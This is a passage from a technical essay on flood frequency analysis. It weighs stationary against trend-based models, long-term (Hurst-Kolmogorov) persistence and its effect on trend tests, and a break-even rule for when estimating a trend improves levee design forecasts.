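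Koutsoyiannis and Montanari allow a similar step when a process is stationary but not ergodic, for example when chance picks a multiplier once and applies it to the whole history. They reason that a physical system has only one history, so the modeller can treat the multiplier as fixed at the value it took and study the ergodic process that remains. By the same reasoning, a river with a trend has one slope, which the modeller can estimate.

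These calculations don't make trend models safe to use. The standard errors above assume independent years and a straight-line trend. Persistence would make them larger, and no regression can show that the line will continue. A curve may fit the record equally well but give a different flood for 2075. Serinaldi and colleagues state the point more carefully than the 2015 paper did. They say that the sample mean of a nonstationary process is not representative unless the analyst accounts for the source of the nonstationarity, and they regard nonstationary modelling as legitimate if it uses information from outside the record.

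### How much wider, and in which direction

As described earlier, Milly and colleagues replied to the advice to use a stationary model with larger uncertainty by arguing that a larger spread in the future is itself nonstationarity. That does not follow when the wider model also describes the past, as with the variance of 0.38, or when a conditioned forecast becomes less certain further into the future.

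But a planner worried about warming wants to allow for an influence that was weak or absent when the gauge recorded most of its data. Adding spread for that purpose makes the future distribution different from the past one, and Milly and colleagues are right about this. A spread estimated from past swings will cover the effects of warming only if those effects are no larger than the swings.

How much of this is about words becomes clearer when the same river goes through four models, all with a standard deviation of 15 around the mean:

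| Assumption about the mean | Type of model | 1% flood |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | Stationary | 134.9 |
| Drawn afresh each year, standard deviation 8 | Stationary | 139.5 |
| Random walk from 100, after 64 years | Nonstationary | 139.5 |
| Rises by 10 by the design year | Nonstationary | 144.9 |

The random yearly mean is stationary and the random walk is not, but both give the same flood in that design year. High floods would cluster under the random walk but not under the yearly draws. The choice of levee height depends on how much spread the engineer adds and whether the model includes a trend in the mean, not on whether the model is labeled stationary.

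An engineer who builds for 139.5 is hedging. If the mean rises by 10, the yearly chance of overtopping is 2.4%, which is worse than the intended 1% but half the 4.8% that a levee built for 134.9 would face. If the mean stays at 100, the chance is 0.4% and the levee is slightly too high. A levee built for 144.9 would cost more, but its yearly chance of overtopping would be 1% if the mean rose and about 0.1% if it did not.

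The hedge gives rises and falls equal weight. That is reasonable when nobody knows which way the floods will go, as is the case for many single basins. Where physics gives good reason to expect heavier floods, the symmetrical model leaves that knowledge out. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis would use such knowledge if it were reliable, but they warn that an unreliable projection can give the nonstationary model more bias as well as more variance than the stationary one. Lins and Cohn similarly thought that a simple model with well-understood flaws might be preferable to a sophisticated one of uncertain realism. Matalas added that water systems have enough slack to cope with severe stress for fairly short periods, and that nobody had yet reached the limit of the stationary assumption's usefulness.

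These are the claims that matter for design, and they are empirical. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis recommend choosing between the two kinds of model by their bias and variance, which requires evidence about how well each one forecasts. The definition of stationarity cannot provide that evidence. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis acknowledge that the debate "becomes a discussion on just semantics" unless it leads to reliable solutions.

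The 2014 and 2015 papers also don't specify how much wider the uncertainty should be. The 8 in the example is invented, and a different number would change the levee design. Koutsoyiannis had proposed in 2011 to derive the extra uncertainty from long-term persistence. He argued that ordinary stationary models, which omit persistence, underestimate uncertainty just as nonstationary models do.

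## Long-term persistence as an explanation of apparent trends

Harold Edwin Hurst, a British scientist working in Egypt, came across long-term persistence while working out how large a reservoir the Nile needed to carry water over from wet years to dry ones. He took a record of annual flows, subtracted the mean from each, and kept a running total of the differences. The gap between the highest and lowest totals, R, is the storage needed to release exactly the mean flow every year of the record. He divided R by the standard deviation of the flows, S, to compare different records.

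If years are independent, R/S grows in proportion to the square root of the record's length, n. In 1951 Hurst reported that in natural records it grows faster, roughly as n^H. According to O'Connell, Koutsoyiannis and colleagues (2016), in *The scientific legacy of Harold Edwin Hurst*, he analysed about 900 annual series of river flow, rainfall and water levels. The exponent H, now known as the Hurst coefficient, ranged from 0.46 to 0.96 and averaged 0.729, compared with the 0.5 predicted for independent years. Part of the gap comes from his formula for estimating H, which gives about 0.62 for 100 independent values. But in 1956 Langbein obtained 0.72 from Hurst's data with a different method, based on the scatter of averages over shorter periods.

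Hurst suspected that high years tend to follow high years and low years tend to follow low ones. In 1968 Benoit Mandelbrot and his co-authors proposed a stationary process that behaves this way. Kolmogorov had already described it mathematically in 1940, while studying turbulence. Koutsoyiannis calls it the Hurst-Kolmogorov process, and others call it fractional Gaussian noise. If rivers behave like this, a decades-long rise in floods may be a natural fluctuation rather than a trend.

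### What a century of data is worth

The process follows a scaling law. If single years have standard deviation σ, the average of n consecutive years has standard deviation

σ / n^(1−H)

With H = 0.5 this is the familiar σ/√n for independent years. Persistent series have H between 0.5 and 1, so averaging removes less of the variation. The effective sample size is the number of independent years that would fix the mean equally well:

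n′ = n^(2−2H)

For a record of 100 years:

| H | Effective years | Standard error of the mean | Years needed for a standard error of 0.10σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.10σ | 100 |
| 0.7 | 15.8 | 0.25σ | about 2,200 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 0.40σ | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.63σ | 10 billion |

With H = 0.8, the 68 years of the Moose River record would tell us about as much about the mean as 5.4 independent years. The standard error of the mean logarithm would rise from 0.017 to 0.060. The invented trend used earlier, 0.001 a year, adds 0.05 in half a century, which is less than that standard error.

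Persistence has this effect because the correlation between years fades slowly. For years j apart, it is approximately H(2H − 1)j^(2H−2), a power law. In a Markov process, where each year depends directly only on the one before, correlation fades exponentially. With H = 0.8, neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.52. For years 20 apart, the correlation is 0.14 in the Hurst-Kolmogorov process, but about two in a million in a Markov process with the same correlation between neighbouring years. A century of the Markov series is equivalent to about 32 independent years, five times as many as a century of the Hurst-Kolmogorov series.

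Persistence also tends to look weaker than it is in a short record. The sample mean follows whatever swing the record contains, so deviations from it are smaller than deviations from the true mean. Koutsoyiannis calculated in 2011 that, for a 100-year record with H = 0.9, the usual estimate of the standard deviation is 22% too low on average, and the usual estimate of the correlation between years ten apart is 79% too low.

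### The Nile gauge and the Athens drought

A climacogram is a plot of variance against averaging scale, and it shows whether a record follows the scaling law. Koutsoyiannis (2018), in *Modelling extreme rainfall in the era of climate change concerns*, builds one from 849 annual minimum water levels at the Nilometer, an ancient gauge on the Nile:

1. Calculate the variance of the 849 annual values.
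2. Average the values in pairs and calculate the variance of the 424 two-year means.
3. Repeat for three years, four years and so on, up to 84 years, a tenth of the record.
4. Plot the variances against the number of years averaged, with both axes logarithmic.

Independent data give a straight line with a slope of −1. A Hurst-Kolmogorov process gives a slope of 2H − 2 once the sample variances are corrected for bias. The Nilometer record fits H = 0.87, which gives a slope of −0.26.

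In the 2011 paper, Koutsoyiannis had used 663 years of data from the same gauge and obtained H = 0.89. He also made an artificial series of the same length and spread, in which each "year" was the lowest of 36 roulette spins. Its 30-year averages hardly changed, whereas the Nile's varied widely. The modern flow record at Aswan, which covers 131 years, gave H = 0.85, although he warned that other estimation methods may give different values. Monthly lower-atmosphere temperatures since 1979 and a monthly index of North Atlantic sea temperature since 1856 both gave 0.99.

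His main example is the Boeoticos Kephisos, a river that supplies Athens. Its flow declined for most of the twentieth century. A drought followed from 1988 to 1994, when flow averaged 44% of its earlier mean. If years were independent, the worst ten-year dry spell on record should occur about once in 100,000 years. With the river's estimated H of 0.79, a spell that dry should occur about once in 270 years, and the long decline is ordinary behaviour.

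Koutsoyiannis compared this with extending the downward trend. The extended trend reaches zero flow by 2050, and because it "explains" part of the past variation, the standard deviation around it falls from 70 to 55 millimetres of runoff. He called both results absurd. Under his own model, the uncertainty range for a 30-year average is about 200% of the mean, compared with 50% if years were independent. The managers of the Athens water supply plan for the wider range.

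The example is convincing evidence against both a straight-line trend and independence between years. The 270-year figure is much less certain because H and the mean are both estimated from about a century of data that includes the drought. Under the scaling law, a record of that length contains about as much information as seven independent years.

### How persistence misleads trend tests

Persistence affects slopes as well as means. For a line fitted by least squares to a long Hurst-Kolmogorov series, the standard error of the slope is approximately

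6σ √[(1 − H)/(1 + H)] / n^(2−H)

For the river used earlier, with a standard deviation of 15 cubic metres per second, that gives the following standard errors, in cubic metres per second per year:

| Length of record | Independent years | H = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 68 years | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 100 years | 0.05 | 0.12 |

With a century of data, a slope of 0.2 is nearly four standard errors from zero if the years are independent, but only 1.7 if H is 0.8. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore find many trends that do not exist. *Effect of persistence on trend detection via regression* (Matalas and Sankarasubramanian, 2003) says it is generally recognised that persistence makes tests reject true null hypotheses too often. *Nature's style* (Cohn and Lins, 2005) measured how often this happens.

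They simulated series with no trend, in seven lengths from 100 to 2,000 values and at five strengths of persistence, from H = 0.5 to H = 0.9. To each of the 35 combinations they applied four trend tests, all set to give false alarms 5% of the time:

| Test | Assumption about the scatter | False alarms under strong persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | Independent years | About 50% at H = 0.85 |
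| Autoregressive | Markov dependence | About 25% at H = 0.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | Long-term persistence | Up to nearly 15% |
| Adjusted likelihood ratio | Long-term persistence, with a corrected threshold | Close to 5% |

A likelihood ratio test compares how probable the data are under the best model with a trend and under the best model without one. Longer records did not solve the problem of false alarms. When there was no persistence, the adjusted test detected real trends almost as often as ordinary regression did. Persistence makes real trends harder to detect with any test.

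Cohn and Lins then turned to a real series, the average temperature of the northern hemisphere for the 149 years from 1856 to 2004. Every method gave a similar slope, between 0.0045 and 0.0053°C a year. The p-value, the chance of a slope at least that large if there were no trend, depended enormously on the assumed scatter:

| Assumption about the scatter | p-value |
|---|---|
| Independent years | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁷ |
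| Markov dependence | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| More flexible short-term dependence | 0.00017 |
| Long-term persistence | 0.0048 |
| Long-term persistence, adjusted test | 0.0094 |
| Long-term persistence plus Markov dependence | 0.071 |

In their words, "25 orders of magnitude of significance vanished" between the first row and the last. But the trend was still significant at the 1% level when they allowed for long-term persistence alone. It lost significance at the usual 5% level only when they allowed for short-term dependence too. The figure in the last row comes from the unadjusted test, which gives too many false alarms, so the adjusted figure would probably be higher.

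Cohn and Lins accepted that the planet had warmed, but suggested that natural dynamics might have caused the warming. They also suggested that statistical significance "is meaningless when discussing poorly understood systems". A p-value of 7% shows only that their most flexible persistent model could produce such a rise fairly easily, and does not establish the cause of the warming.

The climate scientist Rasmus Benestad (2005), in *Naturally trendy?*, complained that Cohn and Lins "pitch statistics against physics". A planet's average temperature cannot wander freely, because it has to be consistent with the energy the planet receives and loses. This is a good reply for global temperature, but it is less useful for floods at a single gauge, where an analyst has no comparable energy budget for estimating how far the 1% flood can drift.

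### Persistence in flood records

Most of Koutsoyiannis's examples are averages or annual minimums. For floods, he relied on evidence of clustering. On the Danube at Vienna, for example, five of the nineteenth century's six largest floods came in its last two decades. If floods occurred at random, the chance of at least five of the six occurring in those 20 years would be about 1 in 600. The chance would be higher if an analyst picked the 20-year period after seeing the record.

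Lins and Cohn applied the argument to floods in their 2011 paper and concluded that in such circumstances "humility may be more important than physics". They had presented a version at a 2010 workshop (Olsen, Kiang and Waskom, eds., 2010, *Workshop on Nonstationarity, Hydrologic Frequency Analysis, and Water Management*). Setting aside understood causes such as urbanisation, they argued that an analyst usually can't distinguish a stationary process from a nonstationary one unless the change is large enough to be obvious without a test. They cited a calculation by Koutsoyiannis and Montanari in which 1,700 persistent observations carried as much information as three independent ones, which the formula above converts to an H of about 0.93.

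The apparent trend also depends on the choice of dates. Lins and Cohn cite a study of Alaskan temperatures, which rose overall between 1951 and 2001. Outside the Arctic part of the state, temperatures fell slightly from 1951 to 1975 and again from 1977 to 2001, but jumped by 3°C between the two periods. Whether an analyst finds warming or cooling depends on whether the period includes the jump.

Lins and Cohn then applied the adjusted test to annual flood peaks at 1,491 US gauges for 1948 to 2007. They found a mix of rising and falling floods, which Lins also described in the WMO note, and the p-values gave essentially no evidence of trends. They concluded that any climate effect on floods was still too small to measure.

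This is weak evidence about a single river. Suppose a river's floods had H = 0.8, varied as much as the Moose River's, and rose by 0.001 a year on the logarithmic scale. With 60 years of data, a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect that rise only about one time in eight, even if the analyst knew H exactly. Persistence therefore strengthens Vogel and colleagues' argument about missed trends. But a rise shared by most rivers should still have produced a surplus of upward trends across so many gauges, although neighbouring rivers share the same weather and so are not independent tests.

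### When a trend looks like persistence

Conversely, a real trend makes a record look persistent. Suppose a river's mean flood rises steadily from 90 to 110 cubic metres per second over a century, with independent scatter of standard deviation 15. The expected variance is about 259 for single years and 59 for ten-year means. Without the trend, the second figure would be a tenth of the first. An analyst who applied the scaling law to these two variances would infer H = 0.68, although the scatter has no persistence. Using that H to test the slope, the analyst would find it about two standard errors from zero instead of nearly four.

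Benestad raised this problem when he asked whether Cohn and Lins's test was circular. An outside influence such as greenhouse warming raises the measured persistence, so the measurement does not describe the climate's natural variability. In a 2012 RealClimate post, he made the same objection to other persistence models, which he thought overstated the natural noise.

The objection only partly applies to Cohn and Lins. They estimated the slope and the persistence together, so their trend model did not have to treat a straight-line rise as persistence. Their no-trend model did have to, but a test should fit the no-trend explanation as closely as possible. The larger problem is that warming has not followed a straight line, and the model treats the bends that a line cannot fit as persistence.

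O'Connell, Koutsoyiannis, Montanari, Lins, Cohn and colleagues discuss a 1983 proof by Bhattacharya and colleagues that a trend added to short-memory data can produce Hurst's result. They reply that such a trend would make the mean grow indefinitely, which may have no physical justification. But a trend that eventually ends can still mislead someone with a century of data, as the example of the rising river shows.

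Their better reply comes from very long records. They report that no one has seen H fall towards 0.5 as hydrological and climate records get longer, and that reconstructions of the Earth's temperature have H above 0.90 over as much as 500 million years. Industrial greenhouse gases cannot explain persistence over such long periods. But changes in the Earth's orbit are known to set the timing of the ice ages in those reconstructions, so some of this persistence is also the effect of outside influences.

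### How well anyone can estimate H

Even without a trend, H is hard to estimate from the records engineers have. In 1973 Wallis and O'Connell found by simulation that statistical tests had little power to tell one persistent model from another. Models whose correlation eventually fades exponentially can match Hurst's law for up to 10,000 years. In 1978 Hipel and McLeod fitted models of this kind to 23 series between 96 and 1,164 years long. The models reproduced Hurst's statistic in every case, and Hipel and McLeod argued that explaining it did not require fractional Gaussian noise.

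Koutsoyiannis's artificial series of shifting levels, described earlier, is another, unintended example. Its climacogram suggests H = 0.75 at scales near 100 steps, but its true H is 0.5, because the levels last for exponentially distributed times and so the correlation fades exponentially.

He regards such series as evidence that persistence means long-term change and needn't involve any memory. This answers a 1974 objection by the Czech hydrologist Vít Klemeš that a river cannot remember its infinite past. Koutsoyiannis also notes that, in practice, fluctuations on three time scales are enough to imitate the process. A levee has to last for decades, so its designer needs a model with realistic swings over decades, even if the model is unrealistic over 10,000 years. A simple Markov model may not produce even those decadal swings, as the difference between 32 and 6.3 effective years shows.

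Estimates of H can be too high or too low. Serinaldi and colleagues argue that annual data often understate persistence, and that daily records allow a better estimate because they contain far more values. They studied records from 1950 to 2011 for 250 US streams with little human interference. Deriving the variability of annual values from the daily records could dramatically change the results of the trend tests.

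### Attempts to separate the two

Testing one record for both a trend and persistence does not establish which one explains the apparent change. Serinaldi and colleagues constructed two artificial rivers, one with a real step and the other with H = 0.8 and no step. When they split each record at the apparent break, neither half of either record showed significant correlation between years. A careful analyst would conclude that the step had caused the apparent persistence in both rivers, but this was true only of the first.

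Economists have the same problem. *Fractional integration and cointegration* (2022), a review, describes a 2001 result by Diebold and Inoue that occasional random shifts in level can produce typical long-memory behaviour. According to the review, structural change and long memory are "two different labels for the same phenomenon" in the settings Diebold and Inoue studied. Such random shifts are also compatible with Koutsoyiannis's stationary view. A trend with an outside cause is different, because the cause gives a reason to expect the change to continue.

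Statisticians have been designing tests to distinguish trends from long-term persistence since 1986, as *Robust Discrimination between Long-Range Dependence and a Change in Mean* (2018) recounts. These tests can work in principle, because a steady trend puts most of its extra variance into the slowest fluctuations a record can show, while persistence spreads it over many time scales. But a flood record of 60 or 70 years contains few slow fluctuations to compare.

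Work from 2026 has not removed this limit. *Quantifying Long-Range Dependence in Object-Valued Time Series* (2026) extends methods for estimating H to series in which each value is a whole distribution or a set of proportions, but leaves the problem of distinguishing long memory from level shifts to future research. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026) allows H to change with time, and warns that short records and measurement error limit the conclusions that can be drawn. A model with a changing H is also nonstationary, so it adds another possible explanation for the same data.

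Deschatre, Hoffmann and Rosenbaum (2026), in *Rainfall is rough*, estimate a Hurst exponent between 0.01 and 0.1 from rainfall records and reconstructions that extend over centuries to millennia. Their exponent measures how the typical difference between two values grows with the time between them, so their low estimates do not necessarily contradict Hurst's findings. By their measure, a Hurst-Kolmogorov series with H = 0.8 would have an exponent of about 0.11 for gaps of 1 to 10 years, and 0.03 for gaps of 10 to 100 years. Their results are therefore compatible with strong persistence, but also with very little. They also propose a mechanism in which each cell of rain triggers between 0.90 and 0.99 further cells on average, so one burst can set off a very long chain. If they are right, slow swings in rainfall could arise from the way storms cluster, without any change in the climate.

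### The extra parameter

Adding the persistence parameter H to a log-Pearson model gives it four parameters, as many as the trend model has. The two models are therefore equally simple by that measure, although some people prefer persistence to a trend on grounds of simplicity.

An error in the slope shifts the mean of the forecast by an amount that grows with the forecast's length, whereas an error in H changes the forecast's width and leaves its centre roughly where it was. With 68 years of data, H = 0.8 and a standard deviation of 15 cubic metres per second, the slope has a standard error of 0.19 cubic metres per second per year. For a forecast 50 years past the end of the record, or 84 years from the record's midpoint, that alone gives the mean a standard error of about 16 cubic metres per second.

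Overstating the uncertainty can still be expensive. An engineer with a century of data who assumes H = 0.9 when the true value is 0.7 will overstate the standard error of the mean by a factor of 2.5, and may build much too high. Koutsoyiannis accepts that uncertainty about H adds to the total uncertainty. A model with both a slope and H has five parameters to estimate from the same few decades of floods.

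## When an extra trend parameter reduces forecast error

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis warned that a trend's extra parameter could add more variance to a forecast than the bias it removes. Whether it does depends on how steep the trend is. A short calculation gives an exact answer if the trend is a straight line and the years are independent.

### The break-even slope

Suppose a record has n annual values that scatter around a straight line of slope b with standard deviation σ. A forecaster wants to estimate the mean for a year d years after the midpoint of the record. The squared distances between each year and the midpoint sum to S = n(n² − 1)/12.

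The constant-mean model uses the average of the record as its forecast. The average has a variance of σ²/n, and because it describes the midpoint, it misses the future mean by bd. The trend model has no bias, but its slope has a variance of σ²/S, and the forecast multiplies any error in the slope by d. The expected squared errors are therefore

constant mean: σ²/n + b²d²

trend: σ²/n + σ²d²/S

The first terms are the same, and d² cancels from the second. The trend model has the smaller error exactly when

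|b| > σ/√S

The right-hand side is the standard error of the slope estimated from the record. Including a trend therefore improves the forecast if the true slope is larger than this standard error, whether the forecast is for next year or for the next century.

With 50 years of data, the standard error of the slope is 0.0098σ a year, so the mean has to change by about 0.49σ over the record for the trend to be worth including. For the river used earlier, with a standard deviation of 15 cubic metres per second, that is about 7 cubic metres per second. For a forecast 50 years past the end of the record, d is 74.5, and the standard error of the forecast mean is 0.14σ for the constant-mean model and 0.74σ for the trend model.

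The choice of model does matter more at longer forecast horizons. If the river has no trend, the trend model's squared error is about four times that of the constant mean in the last year of the record, and 28 times that of the constant mean 50 years later.

Vogel and Kroll (2020), in *A comparison of estimators of the conditional mean under non-stationary conditions*, derived the same trade-off for the last year of the record. When there is no trend, the regression's squared error is three to four times that of the simple average. The two methods have equal error when a one-sided test of the slope gives a p-value of about 0.17, roughly the value for a slope equal to its standard error. They also cite a national study of unregulated US rivers, in which flood trends over 50 years had an average p-value of 0.264 and low-flow trends 0.132. By that threshold, including a trend was worthwhile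 on average for low flows but not for floods.

Koutsoyiannis and Serinaldi both commented on a draft of Vogel and Kroll's paper. Vogel and Kroll accept Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's condition that a trend needs a known mechanism. Their calculation assumes that an analyst has already established the mechanism, and it shows that even a real trend with a known cause can be too small to be worth estimating.

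### Useful trends that tests miss

A two-sided test at the 5% level would detect a break-even trend in a 50-year record only about 17% of the time (this figure is unrelated to Vogel and Kroll's similar p-value). Many trends that would improve a forecast therefore fail the test, so critics of trend models can't cite a non-significant result as evidence that a stationary model will forecast better. Advocates of trend models also can't assume that a real trend belongs in the model, because it may be smaller than its standard error.

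With the Moose River's 68 years of data, the invented trend of 0.001 a year in the mean logarithm has a standard error of 0.00087. The trend is slightly larger than its standard error, so including it would slightly reduce the expected forecast error, even though a one-sided 5% test would miss it 70% of the time. With only 30 years of data, the standard error would be 0.0030, and the forecaster would do better to leave the trend out even if they knew it was real.

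In practice nobody knows the true slope, so the forecaster needs a rule that depends on the data. A common one is to include the trend only if it is statistically significant. Another is to fit the trend but hold the forecast mean at the fitted value for the last year of the record, as an updated stationary model does. The next table compares the root-mean-square errors of four rules, in units of σ, for a forecast 50 years past the end of a 50-year record.

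| True change over the record | Chance that a 5% test detects it | Constant mean | Trend | Trend only if significant | Trend held at last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% (false alarm) | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 0.49σ | 17% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 0.98σ | 52% | 1.47 | 0.74 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| 1.47σ | 85% | 2.19 | 0.74 | 1.03 | 1.50 |

At break-even, testing the trend first gives worse forecasts than always including it or always leaving it out. The test usually discards a useful trend, and it keeps a break-even trend only if the estimated slope is at least twice the true one. The estimates that pass average about two and a half times the true slope.

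Holding the trend at its last value is the best of the four methods at break-even. It applies the estimated slope to the 24.5 years from the midpoint to the end of the record, but not to the following 50, so it multiplies any error in the slope by a much smaller number. If the trend is steep and continues, leaving out the change over those 50 years produces a large forecast error.

All these figures treat a forecast that is too low as no worse than one that is too high by the same amount. For a rising river at break-even, the constant-mean forecast is too low almost every time, by about 0.73σ, while the trend forecast is too low only half the time but occasionally by 1.5σ or more. Someone who fears building too low, as in the levee example based on Rosner and colleagues, might therefore prefer one forecast to the other even though their squared errors are equal.

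### Using only recent years

A forecaster can also drop the older data and average the rest. Vogel and Kroll worked out the best fraction of the record to keep, which shrinks as the trend gets steeper. For estimating the mean in the last year, this average beats the regression unless the slope's p-value is below about 0.05. The calculation assumes the forecaster knows how strong the trend is, but having to estimate its strength reduced the advantage only slightly in their simulations.

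Other work supports the idea for current conditions. Blum, Archfield and colleagues (2019), in *Updating estimates of low streamflow statistics to account for possible trends*, simulated low flows using records from 174 US gauges to estimate the weekly minimum flow that a river stays above in nine years out of ten. Using only the most recent 30 years when a test found a trend reduced both error and bias. For floods, *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions* reports better estimates from the most stable segment of a record than from the whole record, but only up to the 25-year flood. A shorter record leaves fewer values for estimating the tail.

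The method is less attractive for the distant future. Yu, Cohn and Stedinger (2015), in *Estimating Non-stationary Flood Risk in a Changing Climate*, tested five ways of predicting the 100-year flood 25 and 50 years ahead:

- the standard stationary method
- a trend model with a known slope
- a trend model with an estimated slope
- the stationary method applied to the last 30 years
- a safety factor, such as adding 25% to the stationary estimate

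The model with the known slope had the smallest error. But the slope is unlikely to be known, and Yu and colleagues thought that runoff from global climate models was almost useless for floods in small basins. They recommended estimating the slope from the record only if the trend was at least 0.5% a year. The stationary method, using the last 30 years, and applying the safety factor also often gave poor results. Cohn, who had earlier shown how easily persistence can be mistaken for a trend, co-wrote this study, in which ignoring a large trend was the worse choice.

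### Persistence raises the bar

The break-even rule still holds if the scatter has long-term persistence, because errors in the average and in the fitted slope remain uncorrelated. But the standard error of the slope is larger, so a trend has to be steeper to be worth including. For a 50-year record and a forecast 50 years past its end:

| | Independent years | H = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of forecast, constant mean | 0.14σ | 0.46σ |
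| Standard error of forecast, trend | 0.74σ | 1.44σ |
| Break-even change over the record | 0.49σ | 0.91σ |

On the Moose River, persistence of this strength would roughly double the standard error of the slope, from 0.00087 to 0.0018 a year, and raise the break-even trend by the same factor. The invented trend of 0.001 would then be well below break-even, and a constant mean fitted to the 68-year record would forecast better.

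The constant mean's standard error more than triples as well, so a stationary forecast also has to allow for persistence.

Vogel and Kroll assumed independent years because they thought the type of persistence in a typical record was extremely difficult to identify. Their p-value cutoff of 0.17 is therefore too lenient for a river with strong persistence. An analyst could correct the standard error by assuming a value of H, but the result for a river like the Moose would depend on that value.

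### Trends in the spread and the tail

Most engineers need the 1% flood rather than the mean. For a normal distribution, that flood is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so any error in the standard deviation is multiplied by 2.33. The squared standard error of the estimated standard deviation is about half that of the estimated mean. A trend in the standard deviation therefore adds 2.33²/2, or about 2.7, times as much variance to the estimated 1% flood as a trend in the mean does.

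The table below shows standard errors for the 1% flood, calculated from large-sample formulas for the 50-year record and the forecast 50 years ahead. The last column applies them to the river used earlier.

| Model | In units of σ | Cubic metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| No trends | 0.27 | 4 |
| Trend in the mean | 0.78 | 12 |
| Trends in the mean and the standard deviation | 1.43 | 21 |

By the same break-even rule, the standard deviation has to change by about 35% over the record before its trend is worth estimating. In the earlier levee example, a 20% increase more than doubled the yearly chance of overtopping. A change can therefore be too small to estimate usefully from a 50-year record and still matter a great deal to the people behind the levee.

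Simulations with more realistic flood distributions give similar results. Yu and Stedinger (2018), in *LP3 Flood Frequency Analysis Including Climate Change*, used the log-Pearson distribution with 40-year records. When trends were within 0.25% a year in either direction, the stationary method was about the best available. For larger trends, including a trend in the mean of the logarithms was better. Estimating a trend in their variance as well helped only when both the mean and the variance were changing by about 1% a year or more. The simple rule fits these results fairly well. For a river as variable as the Moose with 40 years of data, it predicts that including a trend in the mean starts to reduce error when the trend is about 0.44% a year.

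Hecht, Barth and colleagues (2022) covered a wider range of rivers in *Simulation experiments comparing nonstationary design-flood adjustments based on observed annual peak flows*. They generated artificial records with the averages, variability, skew and trends of real annual floods across the contiguous United States. They then compared five ways of estimating the 10-year and 100-year floods: a stationary model, a model with a trend in the centre only, two models with trends in both the centre and the spread, and quantile regression, which fits a line directly to a chosen flood percentile without assuming a distribution.

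No method was best in every case. For some realistic combinations of trends, modelling changes in both the centre and the spread of the flood distribution reduced the error. Quantile regression did especially well when the floods had strong negative skew, but especially badly when they had strong positive skew. Hecht and colleagues single out positive skew combined with growing variability as a difficult case for nonstationary models. It is also one of the more worrying cases, because very large floods become more common.

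Hecht, Fiala and colleagues scored each estimate against the flood for the last years of the artificial record (2022, *Data for simulation experiments comparing nonstationary design-flood adjustments*). The comparison therefore shows which methods describe present conditions well, but it leaves out most of the error from extending a trend into the future.

Of the parameters of the generalised extreme value distribution, the shape parameter ξ adds the most estimation error when it is allowed to vary over time. When ξ is near zero, large-sample theory gives it a standard error of about 0.10 with 50 years of data. Raising ξ from 0 to 0.1 moves the 100-year flood 27% further above the location parameter μ. ξ would have to change by about 0.33 over the record for a trend parameter to remove as much forecast error as it adds. Lennartz, Poschlod and Merz, in *Benefits of the simplified MEV for analyzing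 hourly precipitation extremes*, fitted this distribution to simulated hourly rainfall at 175,545 points in and around Germany, and half of their values of ξ lay between 0 and 0.3. At a single location, ξ would have to cross that whole range in 50 years to justify the extra parameter.

### Confidence intervals for real rivers

Published nonstationary analyses have often reported a changing design flood without estimating its uncertainty. In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) added confidence intervals to three such analyses, which covered Little Sugar Creek at Charlotte, North Carolina; the Red River of the North, on the border of North Dakota and Minnesota; and Assunpink Creek at Trenton, New Jersey.

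Little Sugar Creek drains an urban basin of 110 square kilometres. *Flood frequency analysis for nonstationary annual peak records* had modelled its floods with a distribution whose parameters followed smooth curves through time. Its estimate of the 1% flood ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 cubic metres per second per square kilometre of basin over the 83-year record, compared with 3.2 under a stationary model. Taken at face value, the highest estimate is 60% above the stationary one.

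Serinaldi and Kilsby argued that intervals around such estimates should reflect the limited data and the added complexity of the model. With intervals that do, a nonstationary model fitted only to the flow record may be no more accurate in practice, and the wrong curve can produce physically inconsistent results. They recommended stationary models that allow for persistence whenever the form of the change is uncertain. They accepted nonstationary models where the mechanism is well defined, because the model has to hold for the whole design life of the structure.

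This warning is sound for curves chosen by eye or by fit, but an uncertain trend doesn't always make a forecast worse. A wide interval may correctly reflect uncertainty about a real change, and the break-even rule shows that accepting more variance can sometimes reduce total error. The stationary interval is narrower partly because it doesn't account for possible bias.

A larger comparison came from the US Geological Survey (USGS). USGS's *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* (2025) started with 153 gauges in nine states, all with statistically significant trends or steps in their annual floods, and estimated the 1% flood for 2020. The median 95% confidence limits were:

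| Model | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | −28% | +38% |
| Mean depends on time | −32% | +43% |
| Mean depends on a climate covariate | −26% | +55% |

These differences are smaller than one might expect from the argument about parameters, probably because the forecasts were for the end of the record rather than 50 years later, and because 103 of the 137 time-dependent models used a step, which requires no extrapolation if the new level is assumed to last. At some gauges the upper limit was still more than 400% above the estimate, mainly where records were shorter than 70 years, the scatter was large or there were several outliers.

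The climate covariates (annual precipitation, temperature or snowfall) explained an average of 34% of the variance in floods, compared with 13% for time. Yet the upper limit was higher. To estimate the flood for 2020, USGS also had to estimate the distribution of the covariate in that year, which added error. A covariate can therefore improve the fit without making the forecast more certain.

The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the form of the change. At the South Branch Two Rivers in Minnesota, the floods had both a significant trend and a significant step in 1961. The estimate of the 1% flood for 2020 was 5,287 cubic feet per second with a step and 9,462 with a trend, which is 79% more. That difference is larger than the upper half of a typical interval.

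The case for an extra parameter is much stronger at some gauges. Floods on the Wild Rice River in North Dakota stepped up after 1992 by nearly five standard errors, assuming independent years, and including the step raised the estimated 1% flood from 2,586 to 5,321 cubic feet per second. The standard-error figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because searching a record for its most striking break tends to exaggerate the break's size. But the step is so far past break-even that moderate persistence between years would not change the decision to include it.

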